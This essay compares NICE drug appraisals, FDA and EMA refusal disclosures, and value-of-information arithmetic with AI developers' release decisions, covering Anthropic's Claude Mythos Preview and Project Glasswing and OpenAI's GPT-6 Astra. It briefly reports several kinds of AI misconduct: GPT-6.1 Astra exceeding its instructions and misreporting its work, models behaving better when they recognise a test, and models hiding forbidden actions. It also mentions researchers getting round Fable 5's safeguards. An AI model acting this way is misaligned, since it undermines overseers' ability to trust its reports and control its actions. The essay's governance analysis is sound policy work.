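The guidance opens with the recommendation, which specifies the patients it covers and lets anyone already on the drug continue. It then gives the reasons in half a page of plain language. The committee accepted that patients on the drug lived longer than those on chemotherapy and went longer before their cancer got worse. It could not reliably compare the drug with sacituzumab govitecan, a newer treatment for some of the same patients. Even after the committee allowed for the severity of the disease and for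 benefits that the calculation missed, the most likely estimates of cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) were above the acceptable range.

The longest part of the document covers the evidence and the disputes about it. The main trial, DESTINY-Breast04, compared the drug with chemotherapy in 557 people. The hazard ratio for death was 0.6, which means that at any given time patients on the drug were dying at about 60% of the rate of those on chemotherapy. Nobody disputed that the drug worked, but the assessment group objected that some of the chemotherapy in the trial differed from what the NHS would use at that stage. In response, the company removed the affected patients from both sides of the comparison. This cut the number of patients by more than 30%, but the committee accepted the result.

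A harder dispute was over survival after the trial. The company's model ran for 30 years, far longer than anyone had followed the patients, so somebody had to choose a curve to extend the survival data. Each extra year of life the curve predicts for patients on the drug adds to the QALYs and makes the drug look better value. The company fitted a log-logistic curve to both groups, which implied that the drug would go on reducing the risk of death for more than ten years. The assessment group found this implausible because almost everyone on the drug had stopped taking it and seen their cancer progress years earlier.

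The group preferred a gamma curve for patients on the drug, which gave a lower estimate of survival at five years. Under this curve, however, patients on the drug became more likely to die than patients on chemotherapy after three and a half years, which was also implausible. The group therefore capped the risk of death on the drug at the risk on chemotherapy. Clinical experts could not say which version was right, because they saw very few patients alive after ten years, and they disliked using different curves for the two sets of patients. The committee acknowledged that the group's method had limitations but thought its five-year estimate was more realistic.

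The committee did not always side with the assessment group. The group thought the company's values for quality of life after the cancer progresses were too high, because most of the trial's data came from the first three months after progression, when many patients were still having treatment. The committee agreed that the values were high but used them because they were within the range that NICE had accepted for similar cancers.

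After going through the disputes, the committee lists its preferred assumptions in one place and states the most it would pay, around £30,000 per QALY, which was then the top of NICE's usual range. It chose the top despite important uncertainties because the drug was innovative and patients had few alternatives. The company's final estimate was below £30,000, the assessment group's was substantially above it, and the committee's own assumptions gave a figure "considerably higher" than £30,000. The choice of survival curve and the quality-of-life values had the biggest effect on the result. The committee had accepted the company's quality-of-life values, so the survival curve probably mattered most.

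NICE does not publish the discount on the list price of £1,455 per vial, the quality-of-life values or the exact estimates of cost per QALY, because they are confidential. It does not even say whether the drug would cost more or less than sacituzumab govitecan. Readers can follow the argument and see who prevailed on each point, but they cannot work out how large a price cut would have changed the recommendation. Under its current rules, NICE would disclose somewhat more, because they call for numerical quality-of-life values, and for the QALYs gained whenever it withholds the cost per QALY.

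Even with those gaps, the document covers most of the questions that OpenAI left unanswered when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. NICE names the committee and its chair, and states the rule it applied, the treatments it compared and the result it would have accepted, but it does not set a date for review.

### Two explanations of the same decision

NICE and the companies gave the public much shorter explanations. NICE had briefly paused publication of its final guidance to allow price negotiations, but these failed. According to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down*, NICE called the companies unwilling to offer a fair price, while the companies argued that NICE had misclassified the disease as only moderately severe. NICE estimated in its news release that around 1,000 people would have been eligible for the drug, and said it could decide within weeks if the companies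 cut the price. Fierce Pharma's *England's NICE turns down cancer drug Enhertu—again—amid pricing stalemate* reported the companies' reply that NICE's system for weighting severity "stands in the way" of patients.

Both explanations refer to parts of the same calculation. NICE multiplies the QALYs from a treatment for a severe disease by 1.2, or by 1.7 if the disease is very severe, before it works out the ratio:

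weighted cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ (extra QALYs × severity weight)

The imaginary drug in the earlier example cost £20,000 more and added 0.5 QALYs, a ratio of £40,000. A weight of 1.2 brings that down to about £33,300, which was still above NICE's range in 2024. With that weight, reducing the extra cost to £18,000 brings the ratio down to £30,000. Raising the weight to 1.7 instead brings it down to about £23,500 without a price cut. NICE and the companies could therefore both be truthful in blaming the price and the weight respectively.

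The full guidance goes further than either statement. It shows that the company's own calculation under NICE's rules produced a weight of 1.2, the same as the assessment group's. The companies therefore disagreed with the rules rather than with how the committee had applied them. Their objection had some merit. ABPI cites research by the Office of Health Economics in which the public regarded a disease as severe once it took away about 50% of a patient's remaining healthy life, compared with NICE's cut-off of 85%. ABPI represents drug companies and wants the cut-off lowered, but the research is relevant to the dispute.

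NICE reversed its refusal in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) attributes the change to the higher cost-effectiveness threshold and to a new method of valuing quality of life, which tends to favour treatments that extend life. A reader who knew only that the companies would not offer a fair price might have assumed that they had since offered one.

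### Refusal letters and press releases

In the breast cancer case, people could check the claims of two opposing parties against a public document. For many years, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down a new drug, the public had only the company's account, if the company gave one. The FDA sets out its objections in a "complete response letter", which it used to keep confidential unless it later approved the drug.

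Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA had access to the letters and could measure what companies left out. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (BMJ, 2015), they split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into separate statements about each drug's deficiencies and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

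The letters contained 687 such statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. The match rate was little higher for the most important subjects, at 16% for statements about efficacy and 15% for those about safety. For 24 of the 61 letters, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company. The company issued no press release for 11 of these letters, and its press releases for the other 13 matched none of the FDA's statements.

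Some of the omissions were serious, which a simple count of statements does not show because it gives minor and major points the same weight. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or efficacy, and 13 of the companies did not mention this. In seven letters it noted a higher death rate among patients who had taken the drug, and only one company disclosed that. A short press release cannot include everything, but lack of space does not explain leaving out a higher death rate or a request for a trial that could take years.

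The FDA changed its practice in July 2025, when it published more than 200 refusal letters from 2020 to 2024, all for products it had since approved. This batch left out drugs that had never reached the market, for which the letters would be most informative. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets and other confidential information removed. Companies can still describe a refusal as they like, but anyone can now check the description against the letter.

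There was no such letter for GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's remarks to journalists may have been a fair summary of OpenAI's reasons, but the figures from drug companies are a reason not to rely on a summary by the product's maker, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Europe's reports on refused and withdrawn medicines

The European Medicines Agency began publishing its reasons much earlier. A 2004 EU regulation requires public access to information about every refusal and the reasons for it, and the agency publishes an assessment report on each refused medicine. The regulation also requires a company that withdraws an application before the agency has given its opinion to tell the agency why. The agency publishes those reasons with its assessment report, if it has one, after removing commercially confidential material.

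A company that expects a refusal therefore cannot keep the agency's criticisms private by withdrawing. The published report may be provisional, since the company might have answered some of the objections had it continued, so it is not equivalent to a refusal. It still records what the assessors had found before the company withdrew. An AI developer that cancels a model after testing it is in a similar position, because it already has at least some results. If it followed the European practice, it would publish those results with its reasons for cancelling and say which tests it had not finished.

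## Choosing between refusing, waiting and releasing when the evidence is uncertain

When NICE's committee refused trastuzumab deruxtecan in 2024, nobody knew how many patients would still be alive ten years later. A developer with a worrying test result is similarly unsure what its model will do when customers use it. Both can decide on the evidence they have or wait for more. Waiting may prevent a mistake, but in the meantime patients or customers go without something that might have helped them. Health economists have a method for comparing deciding now with waiting, and its simplest version needs only arithmetic.

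### Net benefit and the value of information

The method starts from net benefit, which is the gain from an option minus what the same money would achieve elsewhere. After its price cut, the imaginary drug from earlier added 0.5 QALYs per patient for an extra £15,000. Its net benefit is zero if £30,000 buys one QALY elsewhere in the NHS.

In practice nobody knows the 0.5 exactly. Suppose the drug is equally likely to add 0.7 QALYs or 0.3. Its net benefit is then either +0.2 or −0.2, and its expected net benefit (the probability-weighted average) is still zero. A committee that decides by this average has no reason to prefer approval to refusal, or the reverse.

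If the committee could learn the truth first, it would approve the drug in the good case and gain 0.2 QALYs per patient. In the bad case it would refuse the drug and lose nothing. That averages out at 0.1 QALYs per patient, or 1,000 QALYs if 10,000 people need treatment. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI): the expected value of the best choice made after learning the truth, minus the value of the best choice made now. In symbols:

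EVPI = E[max NB(a, θ)] − max E[NB(a, θ)]

Here *a* is an option, such as approving or refusing, and θ stands for all the unknown facts. NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of option *a* if the facts are θ, E is the average over all possible values of θ, and "max" gives the value for the best option. The two terms apply E and max in opposite orders because the committee learns θ before choosing in the first term, but must choose one option for every possible θ in the second.

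Information is worth something only if it might change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy to cut traffic pollution that is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The model predicts about 375, so on current evidence the policy is not worth adopting. Research showing that the true figure was 300 would gain nothing, because the decision would stay the same. If the true figure turned out to be 650, the decision would change, and the gain would be the 150 strokes prevented above the break-even point.

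Perfect information sets an upper limit, because real studies leave some doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) applies the same reasoning to one particular study. If Z is the study's result:

EVSI = E[max E(NB(a, θ) given Z)] − max E[NB(a, θ)]

An analyst works out the best choice after each result the study might produce, averages the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is, and subtracts the value of the best choice now. Subtracting the cost of the study as well gives the expected net benefit of sampling. If that is negative, the study is not worth doing. Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg (2020), in *Value of information analytical methods*, explain how to calculate these measures for the larger models that appraisal bodies use.

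### A worked example: a model that may be harmful

In an invented example, a developer estimates a 10% chance that its new model is harmful. Releasing the model is worth +100 to society if it is safe and −600 if it is harmful, and withholding it is worth 0. The units could be anything that lets people compare benefits with harms.

The expected value of releasing the model now is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

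Releasing the model has an expected value of 30, which is better than 0, so the developer should release it if the decision had to be made today. If the developer could learn for certain whether the model was harmful, it would release the model only if it was safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 90 − 30 = 60.

The developer has an imperfect test, which flags 90% of harmful models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). The table shows how often each combination of model type and test result occurs and how much it contributes to the expected value of releasing the model.

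| Test result | Safe | Harmful | Contribution to the value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 81% | 1% | 0.81 × 100 − 0.01 × 600 = 75 |
| Flagged | 9% | 9% | 0.09 × 100 − 0.09 × 600 = −45 |

Releasing the model regardless of the test result is worth 75 − 45 = 30, as before. Releasing it only if it passes is worth 75. The test is therefore worth 45, and waiting for the result is better if the test and the delay together reduce the value by less than 45.

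Half the models that the test flags are safe, because safe models are much more common to begin with. The developer should still withhold a flagged model, because releasing it is worth +100 if it is safe and −600 if it is harmful, which averages −250.

A more accurate test is not always a better choice. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* applies this kind of analysis to chemical toxicity tests, which differ in accuracy, duration and cost. In the AI example, a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would be worth 58.5. If the delay reduced that value by 25, while the rougher test cost only 10, the rougher test would have a slightly higher net value, 35 compared with 33.5.

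Now suppose the chance of harm is 20%. Releasing the model at once is worth 80 − 120 = −40, so without a test the developer should withhold it. Testing the model first and releasing it only if it passes is worth 60. Two colleagues who put the chance of harm at 10% and 20% would disagree about whether to release the model today, but both should favor testing it first if the delay reduces the value by less than 45.

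### When a release can be undone

Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model when something goes wrong, which limits the harm to −150. With a 10% chance of harm, releasing the model now is worth 90 − 15 = 75, as much as testing first was worth when the harm was irreversible. Testing first would now raise the value only to 79.5.

| Chance of harm | Can the developer undo the release? | Release now | Test first, before the cost of delay | Value of the test |
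|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 10% | Yes | 75 | 79.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | No | −40 (withholding is worth 0) | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | Yes | 50 | 69 | 19 |

This is roughly the difference between publishing a model's weights and offering hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers. Sam Altman gave a similar reason for delaying OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025, saying that weights can't be taken back. If the loss from delay is 30, the developer in the example should test before publishing weights but offer hosted access at once, whether the chance of harm is 10% or 20%. A developer can therefore reach different decisions about the same model on the same evidence without being inconsistent. A developer that decides to withhold a model should also state which kind of release it is ruling out.

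The limit on harm depends on the developer noticing the problem in time. If the chance of that is only even, the average harm is 375 instead of 150, and immediate hosted release is worth 52.5. Some harm also happens too fast for withdrawal to help. For example, an intruder who has used a hosted model to break into a company keeps the stolen data after the developer closes the account. Developers who rely on withdrawal should therefore have evidence of how quickly they can detect and stop misuse.

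Deployers also have to consider irreversibility, because they cannot recover the money they spend installing a system. Suppose a hospital can install an AI system for £100,000. If the system is certain to be worth £110,000 over its life, the hospital gains £10,000 whether it buys now or next year (ignoring the lost year of use). If the system is equally likely to be worth £60,000 or £160,000, buying now still gains £10,000 on average. Waiting to find out gains £30,000 on average, because the hospital can decline to buy if the system is worth only £60,000. The uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even though the system's average value is the same.

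In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) develops this argument for firms that can deploy an AI system, run a limited pilot or wait. Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to put off full deployment, even though it makes AI more useful. A firm that deploys now may get only a fraction of later improvements because its system is built around today's model, whereas a firm that waits can buy the better model. Deploying early is more attractive if the firm can easily replace the model in its system, the system is already very valuable, or staff learn a lot from using it.

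A pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A hospital that runs a pilot without checking whether the lessons would apply to full use may therefore gain less than one that waits. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, leaves competition between firms out of the model. Hospitals can often ignore competition too, but AI developers have to take it into account.

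### Approval, refusal and two options in between

Even if more research would be valuable, the appraisal body still has to decide whether patients should get the treatment in the meantime. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, give NICE four options:

- **Approve** the technology for general use.
- **Approve it with research**, so that patients get it while a study continues. NICE's managed access schemes for medicines work on similar lines.
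- Allow it **only in research**, so that patients get it only by joining a study.
- **Refuse** it.

The choice depends on seven questions, which appear here in plainer words:

1. On current evidence, does the technology provide a net benefit?
2. Would approval commit large costs that nobody could recover?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could the research go ahead if the body approved the technology? (If the technology looks like poor value, could it go ahead without approval?)
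5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as a future price cut or a new competitor?
6. Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Do the benefits of approving now exceed what approval would give up?

Approving a drug can prevent further research on it. Once the NHS pays for a drug, its maker has little reason to fund another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to leave some patients untreated for comparison. NICE also cannot easily force a company to do a promised study by threatening to withdraw approval. Claxton and colleagues point out that taking a treatment away from patients just because the research never happened would be ethically doubtful, so companies would not believe the threat. Approval can therefore do hidden harm to future patients, who lose the evidence that the research would have produced.

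The same researchers tried the framework on several treatments, including clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug that doctors give with aspirin after some heart attacks. Twelve months of treatment looked best on average, but there was almost an even chance that a shorter course, or aspirin alone, was better. A trial could show which was best, but it would probably be impossible once every patient was entitled to twelve months of the drug. Limiting clopidogrel to patients in a trial would do more good than approving it, but only if the trial reported within three years. If it took longer, the patients who went without the drug would lose more health than later patients gained.

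The result was different for enhanced external counterpulsation, a treatment for long-term chest pain in which inflatable cuffs squeeze the legs. At £19,391 per QALY, it was just under the £20,000 threshold. But the machines were expensive, and the health gains took 14 years to make up for the initial cost of treating each patient. Because the condition is long-term, patients could also start treatment later. The analysis favoured allowing the treatment only in research if the study would report within nine years, even if the study could have gone ahead after approval. Perfect information would have been worth about 9,300 QALYs.

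Omalizumab for children with severe asthma was a simpler case. It cost nearly £94,000 per QALY, and the evidence was certain enough that more research was unlikely to bring the estimate below the threshold. Further research therefore had no value for the decision, so the framework supported refusal.

*A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a good average result is necessary for full approval but not sufficient. A poor average result rules out full approval but does not always justify refusal, because a valuable study may be possible only while the technology is in use. Refusal can be right even for a free product if its effects are uncertain enough or it might do harm, which is relevant to AI models that are free to use.

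The framework is more demanding than NICE's practice was at the time. When the researchers reviewed NICE's past recommendations for research, they found little sign that committees had considered irrecoverable costs. But the framework can be useful without QALYs, and an AI developer could answer several of the questions in words.

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. A developer can study such faults before release by giving the model simulated tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The case for waiting is stronger when the research doesn't require release. Other problems may appear only when millions of people use a model, just as a rare side effect may appear only when a drug is widely used. A developer worried about a rare form of misuse might therefore learn more from a limited release with close monitoring than from another month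 of internal tests.

The warning about incentives probably also applies to AI, because a developer that earns money from a model has less reason to pay for tests that might force it to withdraw the model. The developer should therefore do the most important tests before release, or at least commit in advance to doing them afterwards.

### How well the method transfers to AI

The invented example gave exact answers because its numbers were given. AI developers have no equivalent of the QALY or of NICE's threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared AI with other industries and found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. In US aviation, by contrast, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per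 hour of flight. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI companies have mostly set limits on capabilities instead, such as OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common stand-in for risk and notes that a complete model of the risks is extremely difficult to build. A capability limit is easier to test, but it only marks the point at which a developer should take more care. Developers cannot use it to judge whether another month of testing is worth the delay, because it does not account for what users lose by waiting.

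People may also disagree about whose benefits count. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers firms that gain more than the rest of society if a technology turns out well but lose the same amount if it turns out badly. Suppose the developer in the example gains 200 from a safe model, while society gains 100. With a 20% chance of harm, immediate release is worth −40 to society but +40 to the developer. The developer could calculate honestly from the same evidence and still choose a release that leaves society worse off in expectation. In practice the gap would be wider, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

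The probability of harm is an even bigger problem. Engineers can count aircraft failures, and drug companies can count side effects in trials. There are no past cases to count for the worst harms people fear from AI, so an estimate of 10% is somebody's judgement. In the example, irreversible release stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes one in seven, or about 14%. Few people could say with confidence whether a new model's chance of harm was above or below that level.

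The method also assumes that the decision-maker is risk neutral, meaning that only the average result matters. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* illustrates this with a new treatment that cures 65% of patients on average and an old one that cures 55%. A risk-neutral health system chooses the new treatment, even though the estimates are uncertain and the old one might be better. This is reasonable for a body that makes many such decisions, because gains from some will offset losses from others. But later successes might not make up for a disaster caused by one AI model. Someone who therefore counted the loss of 600 as 1,000 would value immediate release at −10, even with a 10% chance of harm.

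Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. In the example, this would reduce the test's sensitivity. If the test caught only half of harmful models, its value would drop from 45 to 21. If it caught 15% or fewer, it would be worth nothing, because the developer would do just as well to release a flagged model. Worse, the developer might not know that the sensitivity had dropped, since it cannot count the faults its tests miss. It would then wait for the result and release the model with more confidence than the test justified.

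Competitors complicate the comparison with doing nothing. If NICE refuses a drug, no other health service will give it to NHS patients. But if one developer withholds a model, another may release something similar, so withholding may not prevent the harm. A developer can include this in the calculation, but it must also account for the benefit a competitor's model would provide, which weakens the case for release. Suppose half the harm would happen anyway because of a competitor's model. Counting only that change raises the value of immediate release from 30 to 60. But half the benefit would probably happen anyway too, and counting both changes lowers the value from 30 to 15.

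These objections rule out using the method as a formula that makes the decision. Its defenders can reply that developers already weigh benefits against harms, and that rough numbers show where people disagree. If one manager thinks the chance of harm is 10% and another 20%, they should look for evidence about the model. If they agree on the chance of harm but one rates the loss from a month's delay at 20 and the other at 80, more safety tests won't settle the argument. Without numbers, both disputes might sound like a difference between cautious and reckless people. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

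Critics can answer that the numbers make guesses look more precise than they are, and that a guess is easy to adjust. A developer that wanted to release its model could lower its estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to 10%, and the recommendation would change from refusal to release. Koessler and colleagues share part of this worry, since a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set limits on capabilities, and for now rely mainly on those limits.

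That is sensible advice for the decision itself, but a developer could publish the point at which its decision would change, as NICE does with its highest acceptable cost per QALY. The developer in the example could say that it withheld the model because it could not show that the chance of harm was below about one in seven, and list the benefits and harms behind that figure. It would not have to claim that the chance was exactly 20%. Outsiders could then dispute the assumptions, and the developer would know roughly how much reassurance it needed from its next tests.

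## Restricting access while evidence is gathered

NICE can choose managed access instead of refusing a medicine or paying for it indefinitely. Patients get the medicine on the NHS for a limited time while researchers collect the evidence the committee lacked, and then NICE decides again. AI developers also give some models to selected users first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A restricted release gives the developer more time, but the developer still has to decide what it needs to learn before that time runs out.

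### How managed access works

NICE considers every medicine it appraises for managed access. As NICE's *Managed access* explains, its staff ask whether more evidence could settle the committee's doubts within a defined period. If the company proposes managed access, they also assess whether anyone can realistically collect the data, and how much extra work this would create for patients and the NHS. A cancer drug whose main trial is still following patients may be a good candidate, because a few more years of results will help show which survival projection was right. A drug whose only problem is its price is a poor candidate, since more data won't lower the price.

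NHS England and the company then sign a managed access agreement. One part, the data collection agreement, sets out which patients qualify, which clinical assessments they will have, what data to collect and analyse, and who is responsible for what. It lasts for the shortest time that will produce enough data, up to five years. The other part contains the commercial terms, which must protect the NHS against the uncertainties in the evidence. During data collection, an oversight group meets regularly to check the quality and quantity of the data and discuss any safety problems. Its members may include NICE and NHS England staff, doctors, patient organisations and the company.

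The money comes from two funds of £340 million a year each, the Cancer Drugs Fund and, for other conditions, the Innovative Medicines Fund. In a written answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said that no new non-cancer medicine had yet entered managed access through the Innovative Medicines Fund, although several that the fund had considered had gone on to routine funding. NICE's list of medicines in managed access now includes gene therapies for the blood disorders haemophilia B and beta-thalassaemia, and trastuzumab deruxtecan for two groups of patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, although NICE refused the same drug in 2024 for patients with low levels of HER2.

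When the agreement reaches its end date, NICE updates its guidance and decides whether the NHS should fund the medicine routinely. If the evidence shows the medicine is poor value, NICE refuses it. NICE does not explain on its page what then happens to patients already taking it. When NICE refused trastuzumab deruxtecan in 2024, it let existing patients continue. The case for doing so is stronger after managed access, because the NHS starts patients on the medicine knowing that NICE might later refuse it. Their treatment may continue for years, so the agreement should settle who will pay for it before the first patient starts.

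### The Cancer Drugs Fund before and after 2016

The original Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs that NICE had refused or had not yet appraised, and spent about £1.27 billion before its reform in 2016. Many of the drugs did not meet the thresholds for a clinically important benefit. The fund's supporters hoped that it would also show how well the drugs worked, but nobody systematically collected data on patients' outcomes, so the NHS could say little about whether the patients had lived longer or better.

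NHS England noted in its rules for the replacement that the independent Cancer Taskforce and the National Audit Office had both found the old fund unsustainable. In February 2016, its board approved a managed access scheme with "clear entry and exit criteria". NICE became responsible for deciding which drugs entered the scheme and which left it with routine funding.

By late 2022, 53 uses of cancer drugs had entered managed access through the new fund and 26 had left it, according to NHS England (2022). NICE recommended 22 of the 26 (85%) for routine use. Simmons, Lilley and Lee (2022), in *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund*, report 78%, but they count only drugs that NICE recommended for all patients who had been eligible in the fund. They also found that drugs stayed in the fund for an average of 2.7 years, although the data collection period planned in the agreements was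 1.8 years.

Sim (2018), in *The new Cancer Drugs Fund has quietly reached a significant milestone*, called the reformed fund a success because it moved many drugs into routine use and stayed within its budget. The high approval rate could also reflect NICE's entry rule, which admits only drugs that could plausibly be cost-effective, so most should be expected to pass. Some companies may also have cut their prices at the end. Jordan, writing for the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, argues in *Could more medicines be recommended for routine commissioning* that some drugs could have had routine funding from the start. Simmons and colleagues give this some support, as they found that the estimated gain in life expectancy was only 12% higher when drugs left the fund than when they entered. But the committee could not have known in advance which four of the 26 would fail.

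Testing whether the fund works would require comparing how certain the evidence was when drugs entered the fund and when they left. *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*, by NICE staff, notes that no comprehensive evaluation like this exists. Although the approval rate is good evidence that drugs can leave the fund, it is weak evidence that the data collected there changed the committee's mind.

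### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. It still published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it was withholding from general sale. OpenAI published nothing similar when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five months later.

According to the release decision section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model looked so capable early in training that Anthropic reviewed its alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff started using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In tests it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could do this without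 human help. Because this ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work.

In a footnote, Anthropic adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had assessed the model's potential to help make chemical and biological weapons, act against its developers' intentions and speed up research dangerously, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

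The footnote can be read as reassuring, because Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy would not have stopped a release. It also means that outsiders have no written rule to judge the decision by, since they cannot look up how good at hacking a model must be before Anthropic withholds it. By contrast, when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, it could point to a cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on how a new model affects the company's risk assessment, but the release decision section does not identify who decided to restrict this model.

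Anthropic is frank about other matters in the section. It reports that its models had rarely taken clearly forbidden actions, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. It also admits that it found oversights late in the evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

### Project Glasswing

The partner programme had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the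 video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of this class before it released them widely. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

An update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results after 45 days. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

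Finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

### From 50 partners to general release

Anthropic changed who could use models of this class several times in 2026.

| Date | What changed | Who had access |
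|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing began with Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | The project expanded | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: everyone; Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | No customers |
| 26 June to 1 July | Access returned in stages | Fable 5: everyone; Mythos 5: some US organisations at first |
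| 21 August | Mythos 5 began to run security scans in the product Claude Security | Enterprise customers, who see the findings but cannot instruct the model |
| 6 October | A verification programme opened with three levels of access | Security teams that apply and qualify |

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it described as robust enough.

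Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

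This is much better evidence than most developers publish when they lift a restriction. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June and reluctant to say so before the last tests. But it had never said how much resistance to jailbreaks would be enough, so outsiders who saw it change its answer within a week could not check whether the safeguards had met a standard set beforehand.

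Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter had not given specific details of its concern. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

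Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its account was difficult to check because the order came without detailed reasons. The order also left existing users worse off than patients after a typical NICE refusal, because businesses that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it the same day.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time. On 3 September 2026 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later described the model as available to developers but still being rolled out to some paid accounts.

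OpenAI's main delay was in August, before the early access began. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access would let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time for that, because the serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. A business could start scanning its software and perhaps repair the worst problems.

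OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions restricted for longer, and only a small group of trusted testers could use them. It already had a system for this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Everyone else got the models with safeguards, much as Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5.

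### How the programmes compare with managed access

| Feature | NICE managed access | Project Glasswing | GPT-6 Astra's early access | OpenAI's vetted security access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Patients who meet the agreed criteria | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Organisations in Daybreak Access | Researchers and organisations that OpenAI vets |
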